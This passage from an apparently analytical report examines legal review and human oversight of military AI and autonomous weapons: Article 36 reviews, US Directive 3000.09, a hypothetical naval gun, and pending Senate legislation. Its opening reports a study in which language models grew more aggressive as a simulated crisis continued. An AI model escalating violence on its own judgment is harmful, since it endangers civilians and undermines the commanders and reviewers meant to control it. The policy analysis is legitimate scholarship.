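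Drinkall found that language models can become more aggressive as a crisis continues, which is a reason not to let them manage one. His results do not show that speed causes escalation, because the models took turns and had no clock. He tested ordinary commercial models, all now outdated, and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for the military would behave.

The opposing argument is that fast machines can give leaders more time. If a warning comes 25 minutes before impact and analysts need ten minutes to interpret the sensor data, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that does the analysis in one minute gives them 24. It could also expose a false alarm sooner by comparing data from several sensors at once, as officers did by hand in 1979 and 1980.

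This arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on what people do with the time they save. Suppose a planning staff has 200 working hours and each target used to take two hours, so it could prepare 100. If software cuts the planning to ten minutes per target, the staff can still prepare 100 targets and spend another 110 minutes checking each one, or it can prepare 1,200 with no further checking.

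The opening of the Iran war looks more like the second choice. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The software did not require them to use it this way. Before the war, they could have set a minimum review time for each target and accepted a shorter target list on the first day.

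## Weapons reviews under Article 36: which uses an approval covers

Crews operated Patriot in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and planners reportedly relied on Maven to flag old intelligence. A careful reviewer could have expected both uses. International law requires most states to review a new weapon before they use it, but lawyers disagree about how much of its later use the review must cover.

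Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. "Means" roughly covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and "method" covers how the force uses its weapons and equipment.

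### Who has to review weapons, and who does

More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. Some states may conduct them secretly. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), names only six states that had shared their rules: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. France and Britain told the ICRC that they reviewed weapons but did not make their instructions available.

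The United States is not party to the Protocol. It set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the treaty, and conducts them as a matter of policy. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel, also outside the Protocol, calls legal reviews the best way to make sure a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it does not accept Article 36 as an obligation either.

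Lawand writes that the duty to review weapons arguably applies to every state, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out whether its weapons are illegal. Buchan relies on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, this means states must review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield, but the review is narrower than the one Article 36 requires. Article 36 applies from the first study of a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

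In the American system that Lawand describes, the senior lawyer of the service buying a weapon reviews it before the first production contract. The US Navy may not acquire or field a weapon without this review. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, a separate internal procedure. Sweden's review committee includes weapons researchers, medical staff and a foreign ministry lawyer. In the British army, one officer, Justin McClelland, was responsible for reviewing all land equipment when he wrote *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* (2003), which gives his personal views.

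### What "in some or all circumstances" demands

A state may not adopt a weapon if every use of it would be illegal, as with poison. If only some uses would be illegal, the reviewer has to identify and restrict those uses. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous weapon that starts fires. A reviewer could approve it for use against buildings and vehicles with nobody in or near them, but not against people.

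The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans or restricts that type of weapon. If none does, the general rules apply. For example, a weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and the force must be able to aim it at a particular military target. The evidence includes technical descriptions, test results and plans for using the weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review, because the buyer may use it in a different place or connect it to different equipment.

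But a reviewer cannot examine every circumstance. A soldier can shoot a civilian with any rifle, and nobody thinks this makes rifles illegal. The phrase therefore needs a limit, and there are at least three ways to set it.

### Intended, expected or foreseeable use

The narrowest limit is the intended use, the purpose the state wants the weapon for. McClelland comes close to this limit when he asks whether a weapon would cause unnecessary suffering in its "normal intended use". He relies heavily on the "concept of use", a document that sets out how the weapon will fit into a commander's forces. He excludes tactics and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) because they depend on the operation and a reviewer cannot know them in advance.

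The text offers a reasonable argument for this, since Article 36 ties the duty to studying, developing, acquiring and adopting a weapon, and a state does all of these for a purpose. The approach is also practical, because the reviewer has documents and tests for the intended use and may have nothing on any other. But whoever writes the concept of use largely decides what the reviewer examines. If a navy writes "open sea", the reviewer examines use on the open sea, even if the navy later sends its ships elsewhere. McClelland reduces this problem by letting reviewers comment on future rules of engagement when a weapon's characteristics call for it.

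The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol sets a wider limit. As Lawand quotes it, a state has to assess a weapon's "normal or expected use" but does not have to "foresee or analyse all possible misuses". Buchan accepts this standard. Lawand adds that legality depends partly on how a force is expected to use the weapon on the battlefield, and that the reviewer should consider the force's doctrine, tactics and rules of engagement as far as they are known.

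This reading fits the words of the treaty better, since "some or all circumstances" would be an odd way to refer only to those in the buyer's plan. It is also workable, because armed forces learn from exercises and earlier wars how their crews behave. But the commentary does not settle whose expectation counts. Under a navy's manual, an operator may be expected to watch the console all night, while petty officers throughout the fleet expect him to do two other jobs as well.

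The widest limit is reasonably foreseeable use, including likely misuse. Its supporters can point out that the commentary does not require states to analyse all possible misuses, which leaves room for a duty to analyse the probable ones. Lawand also asks reviewers to consider a weapon's "foreseeable effects" and whether forces could use it lawfully in "certain foreseeable situations". It is also usually better to fix a predictable problem in the design than to let a crew discover it in a war.

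This reading has less support than the other two. Considering the foreseeable effects of an expected use is different from considering every foreseeable use, and neither Lawand nor Buchan clearly requires reviewers to predict misuse. Almost anything looks foreseeable after an accident. This reading might also require reviewers to predict crimes by their own army, which few government lawyers would do in writing.

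"Normal or expected use" is the best supported of the three. But "misuse" covers both deliberate abuse and shortcuts. The law already forbids a commander from deliberately firing at a village, whatever the reviewer wrote. But if a tired crew leaves a switch in the quicker position, and most crews would do the same under the same pressure, it is hard to see why that should not count as expected use.

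### A gun approved for the open sea

Suppose a navy equips its frigates with a gun that automatically fires at fast, low objects approaching the ship. The reviewer approves it for the open sea, on condition that an operator watches and can stop it. Two years later, a frigate is escorting tankers through a strait, with helicopters and light aircraft overhead and fast boats all around. Attacks come too quickly for the operator to judge each contact, so the captain leaves the gun in automatic mode.

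Suppose also that the gun wrongly selects one harmless object in every 10,000 that come within range, and that an operator with enough time stops nine out of ten of these mistakes. Five harmless objects a day come within range on the open sea, and 500 in the strait. The gun would then fire at a harmless object about this often:

| | Operator has time to judge | Operator has no time to judge |
|---|---|---|
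| Open sea | Once in 20,000 days | Once in 2,000 days |
| Busy strait | Once in 200 days | Once in 20 days |

The reviewer approved a gun that would make one such mistake in about 55 years. As the captain is using it, the same gun makes one every three weeks, although nobody has changed the gun or its software. The real difference could be larger, because a gun tested on open-sea traffic may also make more mistakes per object in the strait.

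If the reviewer only had to consider intended use, the review was adequate, because the reviewer examined the use the navy intended, which was on the open sea with an operator watching. The approval does not cover the strait. This does not automatically make the captain's decision illegal, because the law of war governs each attack separately, but the captain is relying on a weapon that no lawyer has assessed for these conditions.

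Under "normal or expected use", whether the review should have covered a use depends on what the navy knew. If its frigates pass through straits every year, the reviewer should have considered straits. Automatic mode is harder to judge. Leaving it on was also expected use if exercise records show that crews do so whenever attacks come quickly, but the reviewer could probably treat it as misuse if the manual forbids it and crews had always obeyed.

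If the duty covers foreseeable use, the reviewer had to ask what a crew would do when contacts arrived faster than the operator could judge them. Someone who knew the speed of the missiles and the time an operator needs could have worked this out without any exercise records. The move to the strait was also plausible, since the US Navy sent Aegis, developed for the open ocean, into the crowded Gulf. The reviewer might still have approved the gun for the strait, but with different conditions, such as preventing automatic mode from engaging anything slower than a missile, or allowing that mode only after the navy had cleared the airspace.

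It is also unclear who would order a second review, because the navy has neither bought nor modified anything. Buchan counts only the "structural" use of a weapon as a method of warfare, not the particular tactics of troops in the field. One captain's improvisation would probably not need a review, then, but a fleet order to use automatic mode in every strait might be a new method and require one.

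Lawand recommends that a state review a weapon again when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. The frigate's reports from its first week might count as such evidence, but someone would have to send them to the reviewer. In the procedures she describes, the office that develops, buys or modifies a weapon usually has to request the review. Norway and Sweden also allow their reviewers to start one themselves.

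### Why autonomy strains a single review

A person who fires an ordinary gun can look at the surroundings first, but when a machine selects the target, the reviewer has to know much more about them in advance. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A vehicle that is lawful in dry weather could therefore be unlawful in rain.

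Hagström, speaking at an event summarised in Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, similarly said that a system soon becomes unpredictable outside what he called its "design space", the context its makers had in mind. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, also argue that one can rarely tell from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

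The type of target matters too. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, but a lorry or a house becomes one only through its use or intended use. The ICRC (2026) warns that recognising targets of the second kind depends on subtle, local signs that a general target profile captures poorly.

Good test results may not reassure the reviewer much either. As Buchan notes, developers cannot always explain why an AI system acts as it does, so a good record at telling soldiers from civilians may be due more to luck than to sound design. An enemy can also alter an object's appearance so that the system misidentifies it, for instance classifying a school bus as a military transport.

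The operator's veto also needs testing. In the strait, the captain could claim to have met the condition that an operator watches and can stop the gun, because an operator is at the console and the button works. To find out whether the operator can use the veto in time, the reviewer would need a trial in which contacts, some of them harmless, arrive at the pace of a real attack. The trial would count how many of the harmless contacts the operator stops the gun from engaging. A better condition would include a number, such as allowing automatic mode near other traffic only if the operator has at least 30 seconds to judge each contact.

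### When software changes, and how often to review it

Buchan treats an existing weapon as "new", and so subject to another review, when it undergoes a material change. Changing a program that defends a state's own computer networks so that it pursues attackers into their networks counts as material, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not. McClelland and Lawand take much the same view of upgrades and modifications. The British Ministry of Defence has promised another review after any change in a system's use or capability, a broader test that, taken literally, would cover the frigate in the strait.

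If engineers lower a rule-based gun's minimum target speed from 200 to 60 metres per second, the reviewer can see that helicopters now qualify as targets and ask why. If engineers retrain a learned system, the reviewer has no such rule to read. The engineers may add pictures of one new type of drone to the training data and find only in later tests that the program now also mistakes certain birds for drones, although the gun's range, purpose and rate of fire have not changed. If a system keeps learning in service, there might be no clear point at which it was modified.

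Australia therefore plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons to every stage from the first idea to service with troops. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this, because a changed weapon counts as "new" only if the change is material. He seems right about the text, but a state that reviews only material changes still needs a way to notice them, and with learned systems this means regular testing.

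The practical objection to constant review is the workload. A force with 20 AI-enabled weapons, each updated every two weeks, would need 520 reviews a year, or two every working day. Lawyers working at that rate would soon be approving updates without properly examining them, much as a targeting team does when it has four minutes for each file.

A compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and have lawyers review the weapon again only when the results fall outside limits set in the original approval. This would catch many accidental changes in behaviour, but only in the situations the tests cover.

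### Limits written into the approval

Lawand wants reviewers to attach conditions to their approvals, and wants armed forces to write those conditions into rules of engagement or operating procedures. Reviewers can also demand changes to the weapon. Buchan suggests limiting AI-enabled systems to defence, restricting them to stable and predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout. He thinks the reviewer may have to refuse approval if none of these is possible or sufficient.

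A written condition only works if the crew knows about it. Reviews are often secret, so a captain may not know that the reviewing lawyers considered using the weapon only on the open sea. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites wanted the users of autonomous weapons and their lawyers to know the conditions under which reviewers had examined the weapons.

Conditions can also fail when following them is dangerous. A captain who believes that switching to manual mode will get the ship sunk will probably leave the gun on automatic, even if the operating procedures require manual mode. A technical limit, such as blocking automatic fire at slow targets, is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's restraint. But it can't adapt, and an enemy who learns of the limit may send slow drones. The reviewer has to weigh this risk before recommending such a block.

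### Does targeting software need a review?

As early as 2003, McClelland thought that a system which analyses target data and proposes how to attack falls under Article 36, because it is an integral part of the targeting decision. He excluded systems that only pass on data or show where units are on a map.

By McClelland's test, Maven would seem to need a review in a state bound by Article 36, because it ranks targets and drafts options for attacking them. It also draws the map, a function that alone would not seem to need one.

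Buchan applies a similar test to Israel's Lavender and Gospel and to a third system, Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracks people to their homes. He considers all three means of warfare because they help find targets, even though people make the final decisions. He would have the reviewer of Where's Daddy? warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm and require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians were present or using a smaller bomb.

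The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not all means of warfare. An older US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components that directly cause injury or damage. Under that definition, software that recommends a target to a person could probably go unreviewed, although the bomb that the person then chooses would need review. Other states, such as the Netherlands and Switzerland, define the term more broadly and would include a targeting sensor that forms part of a missile system.

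Buchan treats Iron Dome as a single weapon system because he understands it to run from identification to firing without a break. If a soldier approves each launch, as some accounts claim, his argument is weaker. A human approval step could therefore make it less likely that anyone has to review the software that recommends the launch.

There are sensible objections to reviewing decision-support software. A modern headquarters may run dozens of programs that contribute to targeting, including weather forecasting software, and a rule that covered them all would overwhelm the reviewers. A review also cannot guarantee that the data will be accurate. If lawyers had approved Maven years before the attack on the school in Minab, they would not have known that one database record was out of date.

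But they could have asked whether the program shows the age of its images, whether it flags contradictions between sources, and whether users believe that it does. A reviewer could answer these questions about the software by watching planners use it for a day. It seems reasonable to review programs that propose or rank targets, but not those that forecast the weather.

### What the reviewer leaves to the commander

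An attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. The reviewer decides in advance whether a force can use the weapon lawfully, and under which conditions, but the commander has to decide whether each particular attack is lawful. The Protocol requires commanders to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, and not to attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

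Buchan illustrates the difference with a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears rustling. Her attack is probably indiscriminate. If she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from those trees, it probably is not, though a review of the rifle could not have distinguished the two cases.

The ICRC says commanders who use autonomous weapons must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out is lawful, wherever and for as long as it is active, and must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes after switching it on. If this is taken literally, no captain could promise it with a gun that makes even one mistake in 10,000. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, sets a more attainable standard, that users must be able to "reasonably foresee and limit" what the system does. It adds that states and experts seem to agree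 that users need at least some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings.

In the strait, the captain could warn shipping, ask aircraft to keep away, block the gun's fire towards the busiest lane, and return to manual mode when an attack ends. Only someone on the scene can take these precautions. But the captain cannot examine the software's workings and probably does not know how often the gun selects a helicopter by mistake, so the navy has to find that out before the ship sails.

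If the law expects commanders to foresee how a weapon will behave, somebody has to test it in the conditions they are likely to face. If reviewers consider only the buyer's plan, they may leave difficult environments to the commander, while the commander assumes the approval already covers them. This is the best practical argument for making reviewers look beyond that plan.

Buchan thinks the law allows commanders to conduct Article 36 reviews themselves, with the help of their legal advisers, but that for complicated AI systems they would often lack the technical knowledge or access to the right experts.

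### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed a separate agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The expert group met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, 128 states agreed at the second meeting on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, after long disagreement over the definition. The text also set out possible elements of an agreement but left open whether the agreement would be binding.

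The review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol. The conference did not open treaty negotiations, but its decision goes further than another two years of discussion because the group now has to produce a text. States could still adopt that text as voluntary principles.

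More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block one. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, says Russia obstructed tighter limits by dragging out the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules either.

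Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be hard to define. SIPRI noted in 2023 that states were still debating whether unpredictability could be grounds for a ban, because it often depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

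Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of war applies, including Article 36 for the states bound by it. Buchan and Lawand both expect a state to review its weapons again when its legal obligations change, so a binding protocol would also affect weapons already in service. British and Norwegian reviewers may consider a protocol before it takes effect, because under their national rules they should take account of likely changes in the law. This is mainly so that the state does not spend years buying a weapon it will soon have to give up.

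## US Directive 3000.09: when an autonomous weapon needs approval again

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lists the changes that end an autonomous weapon's approval. The list is fairly specific, but it does not apply to most automatic defences. Article 36 has no such list, so lawyers can disagree about whether a navy must review an unchanged gun again before sending it into busier waters.

The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It is internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. It covers weapons from design to use, apart from a few types such as mines, cyber tools and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Maven is probably one of these, unless the Pentagon adopts CSIS's view that targeting software is itself a weapon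 system.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The standard concerns what a weapon's design allows commanders and operators to do, so a commander might meet it by choosing carefully when and where to switch the weapon on.

The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that work without a human in the loop, so it has no general rule requiring one. Only a semi-autonomous weapon needs an operator to select its targets. An order to attack any tank of a certain model does not count as selecting targets, because a type of target is not a "specific target group".

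The standard requires controls that show trained operators which actions they must take and which the machine will take, what state the system is in, and how to switch its functions on and off. Each service must certify that it has trained its operators to exercise judgment, and must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

But the directive sets no numerical limit on mistakes. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The imaginary gun in the previous section fired at a harmless object once in 55 years on the open sea and once every three weeks in the strait. Most people would accept the first rate and reject the second, but they could disagree about a rate of once a year, and the officials who review the weapon would have to decide for themselves whether that was acceptable.

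### Two approvals by senior officials

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at each of two stages, unless an exemption applies. All three have to agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
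| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Risk | The design and the planned use account for risks to things that are not targets | Tests under realistic conditions have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

"Fielding" means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon it uses in a war an experiment.

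Before fielding, the officials must also check that crews can use the weapon lawfully under rules of engagement that are "reasonably expected to be applicable". The 2012 text mentioned only the applicable rules. Someone must also monitor for changes in the weapon's "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make it fail. Both provisions lead reviewers to consider the weapon's "normal or expected use", as the ICRC's commentary on Article 36 puts it, as well as the buyer's plan.

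### Weapons that skip the senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need these approvals:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons for local defence of bases with people in them, or of ships and vehicles with people aboard. They may select only "materiel targets", in order "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
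3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against materiel.

An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review. The department must also record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

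The second exemption covers Phalanx on a warship. It is limited to materiel targets, which protects a swimmer or a man with a rifle but gives less protection to a pilot, because an aircraft is presumably materiel even with people in it.

Garamone reported that the Pentagon said the core of the directive remained unchanged when it announced the 2023 version. That is true of the standard of human judgment, but the exemptions and procedures changed quite a lot.

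| | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt supervised defences | Protect crewed sites and platforms, and may not select humans as targets | May also protect uncrewed platforms, or fire from a different place on a network, and may select only materiel |
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | Must not select new targets by themselves if communications fail | No such condition, but an intended autonomous mode ends the exemption |
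| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and new senior approval after certain substantial changes |
| Waiver in an urgent case | Cannot cover the legal review | Has no stated exception for the legal review |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is the hardest of these changes to justify. The best argument for automatic fire on a frigate is that a missile may kill the crew. Losing a drone boat may matter a great deal in a battle, but with no crew aboard, there is a weaker reason to let a gun fire without approval near other people's ships and aircraft.

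### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of four senior officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the two-stage review. The new version omits the 2012 version's ban on waiving the legal review. But a separate paragraph requires the services to conduct legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver provision does not mention that paragraph. The better reading is therefore that a waiver removes the senior officials' check on the legal review, but the services must still conduct it.

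The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. The secretary must explain the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The requirement also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. Because the notice comes after the waiver, Congress may not be able to object until the weapon has been in combat for a month.

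### Five changes that end an approval

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs both senior approvals again if it differs substantially in any of five respects. Suppose officials have approved a drone that searches a desert for missile launchers and attacks them without an operator.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | Engineers replace the program that recognises launchers |
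| Intended missions | The drone is to guard a road instead of hunting launchers |
| Intended environments | It is to search a coastal city |
| Intended targets | It may also attack fuel lorries |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The enemy is expected to use inflatable decoys |

The difference must also take the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved", so a broad approval covers more changes. If the officials approved the drone for "land operations", the service could argue that the approval already covered use in a city.

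Smaller changes require only more tests. After the weapon's first operational tests, engineers have to check, using automated tools where possible, that each software change has not degraded critical safety features. This resembles the compromise suggested in the previous section, but somebody has to decide when an update is substantial, and the directive gives no threshold. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when the service or agency asks.

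A more serious ambiguity is that the rule applies to a "modified" weapon or a "variant", but three of the five changes concern the weapon's intended use, and the last concerns the enemy. It is unclear whether a commander who sends the desert drone into a city with the same software has modified it.

A new intended environment seems to count as a modification in itself, since otherwise there would be little point in listing environments. But the wording also allows the opposite reading, and a military service that wants to deploy quickly could argue that the drone is the same one the officials approved and so needs no new approval.

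Commanders have a separate duty that fills part of this gap. They must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. A commander who uses a drone in a city when it has been tested only in deserts is probably breaking that rule, whether or not the drone needs a new senior review.

### A gun with an automatic mode for mass attacks

Suppose the US Army buys a lorry-mounted gun to protect bases against drones. An operator normally approves each shot, and the army describes the gun as semi-autonomous, but the gun also has a mode in which it fires by itself.

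If 30 drones approach at the same time, at the speed and distance used in the earlier example, the operator has 30 seconds for all of them, or one second each. Any competent reviewer could predict that the crew will switch the system to automatic mode.

If the army intends crews to use the automatic mode, even only in emergencies, the directive does not exempt the gun as a semi-autonomous weapon. The rule expressly includes weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes.

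But the gun then qualifies for another exemption, because it defends a base with people in it against a saturation attack, fires only at drones, and has an operator who can stop it. No senior official needs to approve the automatic mode, but the service must still cover it in its own tests and legal review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth now wants the legal review for counter-drone weapons finished within ten days after the necessary information arrives.

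The answer changes with the use:

| Use of the automatic mode | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Against drones attacking the base, with an operator able to stop the gun | Not needed |
| Against drones attacking an uncrewed vehicle on patrol, with the same supervision | Not needed |
| Against people climbing the fence | Needed, because people are not materiel |
| Against parked drones during an advance | Needed, because this is not local defence |
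| Against drones attacking the base, after the crew has taken cover | Unclear, because the design allows supervision but nobody is supervising |
| None planned: the mode is in the software, but the manual forbids it | Unclear, because it depends on what "intended" means |

The last row matters most for foreseeable use. If the manual forbids automatic mode but instructors teach crews to use it in a mass attack, the service plainly intends that use. A strict reader could still call the gun semi-autonomous if everyone expects crews to use the mode but nobody teaches them to. Because the directive ties the exemption to intention, the service can influence whether it applies by what it writes down. Commanders must get specific approval before using a weapon outside the exemptions, but in this case the second exemption would still cover the crew when it switched modes.

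It is also unclear how much supervision the exemption requires. An operator with one second per drone can stop the gun but cannot judge which of the thirty objects is a friendly drone. The department has therefore exempted supervised weapons for defence against mass attacks, when supervision is weakest.

Finally, the list of five changes applies only to weapons that went through senior review, so it doesn't cover an exempt gun. The army could move such a gun from a desert outpost to a base beside a civilian airport without senior review, as long as it remained a supervised defence against drones. The army would have to monitor whether the new surroundings called for more tests, but it would be checking its own decision to move the gun.

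The same applies to the navy's gun in the strait and, for the most part, to Phalanx. The rules on fresh approval are strictest for weapons that seek out targets by themselves, such as the desert drone. That is a sensible priority, but the accidents described so far all involved air defences.

An attack drone is simpler to classify. If it normally waits for an operator's approval but is meant to choose its own targets when jamming cuts the link, it has an intended autonomous mode and no defensive exemption, so it needs senior approval at both stages, even if the army hopes the link will never fail.

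### Critics and defenders of the directive

The directive's defenders can point out that its flexible standard fits both a ship's gun and an attack drone. Garamone stresses the testing, reviews and management oversight that a weapon needs before approval. Just Security argues that the definitions should be updated rather than overhauled. That seems right for the basic distinction between an operator selecting a target and a machine selecting it, which works well in most of the examples above.

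Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit, but says people would have to be confident that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). A rule based on testing and approval could in principle provide that confidence without a person approving each shot.

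Critics want firmer limits, and some want them in law. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to write safeguards into the next defence act. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argues that better definitions will not be enough and that human control should be hard-coded. Hard-coded control could work for an attack drone that can wait for an answer, but a ship's crew would need an exception for missiles a few seconds away, which would reopen the argument about exemptions.

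Hegseth, by contrast, complained in a January 2026 speech of committee cycles "measured in months and years". Two rounds of approval by three senior officials will take time, and an army facing a new type of drone may not have much. But the directive already exempts many weapons for such emergencies and allows waivers for the rest.

### Which text is in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No updated version appears to have been published by early December.

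The 2023 text therefore seems to remain in force. Neither the memorandum, which rescinds an earlier presidential memorandum on AI, nor a missed deadline cancels the directive. The Pentagon could have approved a new version without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. That would break with past practice, since the Pentagon cleared both the 2012 and 2023 directives for public release.

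The memorandum gives some hints about the update. It orders the government to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to test systems rigorously and hold commanders accountable. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not tell the Pentagon to remove it from the directive either. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

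If the rules are revised every year and a weapon takes five years to get from the first approval to the second, its designers may start under one version and finish under the fifth. But a rule that stays the same for a decade, as the first directive almost did, may not suit weapons that learn from data.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to choose a commander for its new drone command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by October. If the update has not been issued when the new commander starts, the 2023 rules will still apply.

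### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. A defence secretary could then no longer abolish that process by issuing a new directive. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

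Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. That phrase comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a separate bill that the committee adopted in part. Kelly's bill defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the directive, so it would leave the existing categories largely unchanged.

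The committee did not try to ban autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the bill as essentially banning lethal force by such systems without appropriate human judgment. This ban is less strict than it sounds because the bill keeps the word "appropriate". The ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon is much clearer.

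The most useful provision may be the less noticed central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. An entry such as "gun selected a helicopter, operator stopped it" would show, before anyone died, that a weapon had become riskier in its new surroundings. Rocco also singles out this record in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. He writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that proposed a five-second delay before machine-recommended attacks.

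The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so Congress could be giving more work to an office with far fewer people.

The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House text separately orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. A Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed. In mid-November the two committees' staff were still negotiating a compromise.

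Both bills expire if Congress passes neither by 3 January 2027. The Senate's language might return after that, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, who helped write it, is in line to chair the committee. So far, the only part of this history that Congress has enacted is the requirements to report waivers, approvals and deployments.

### The October 2026 audit

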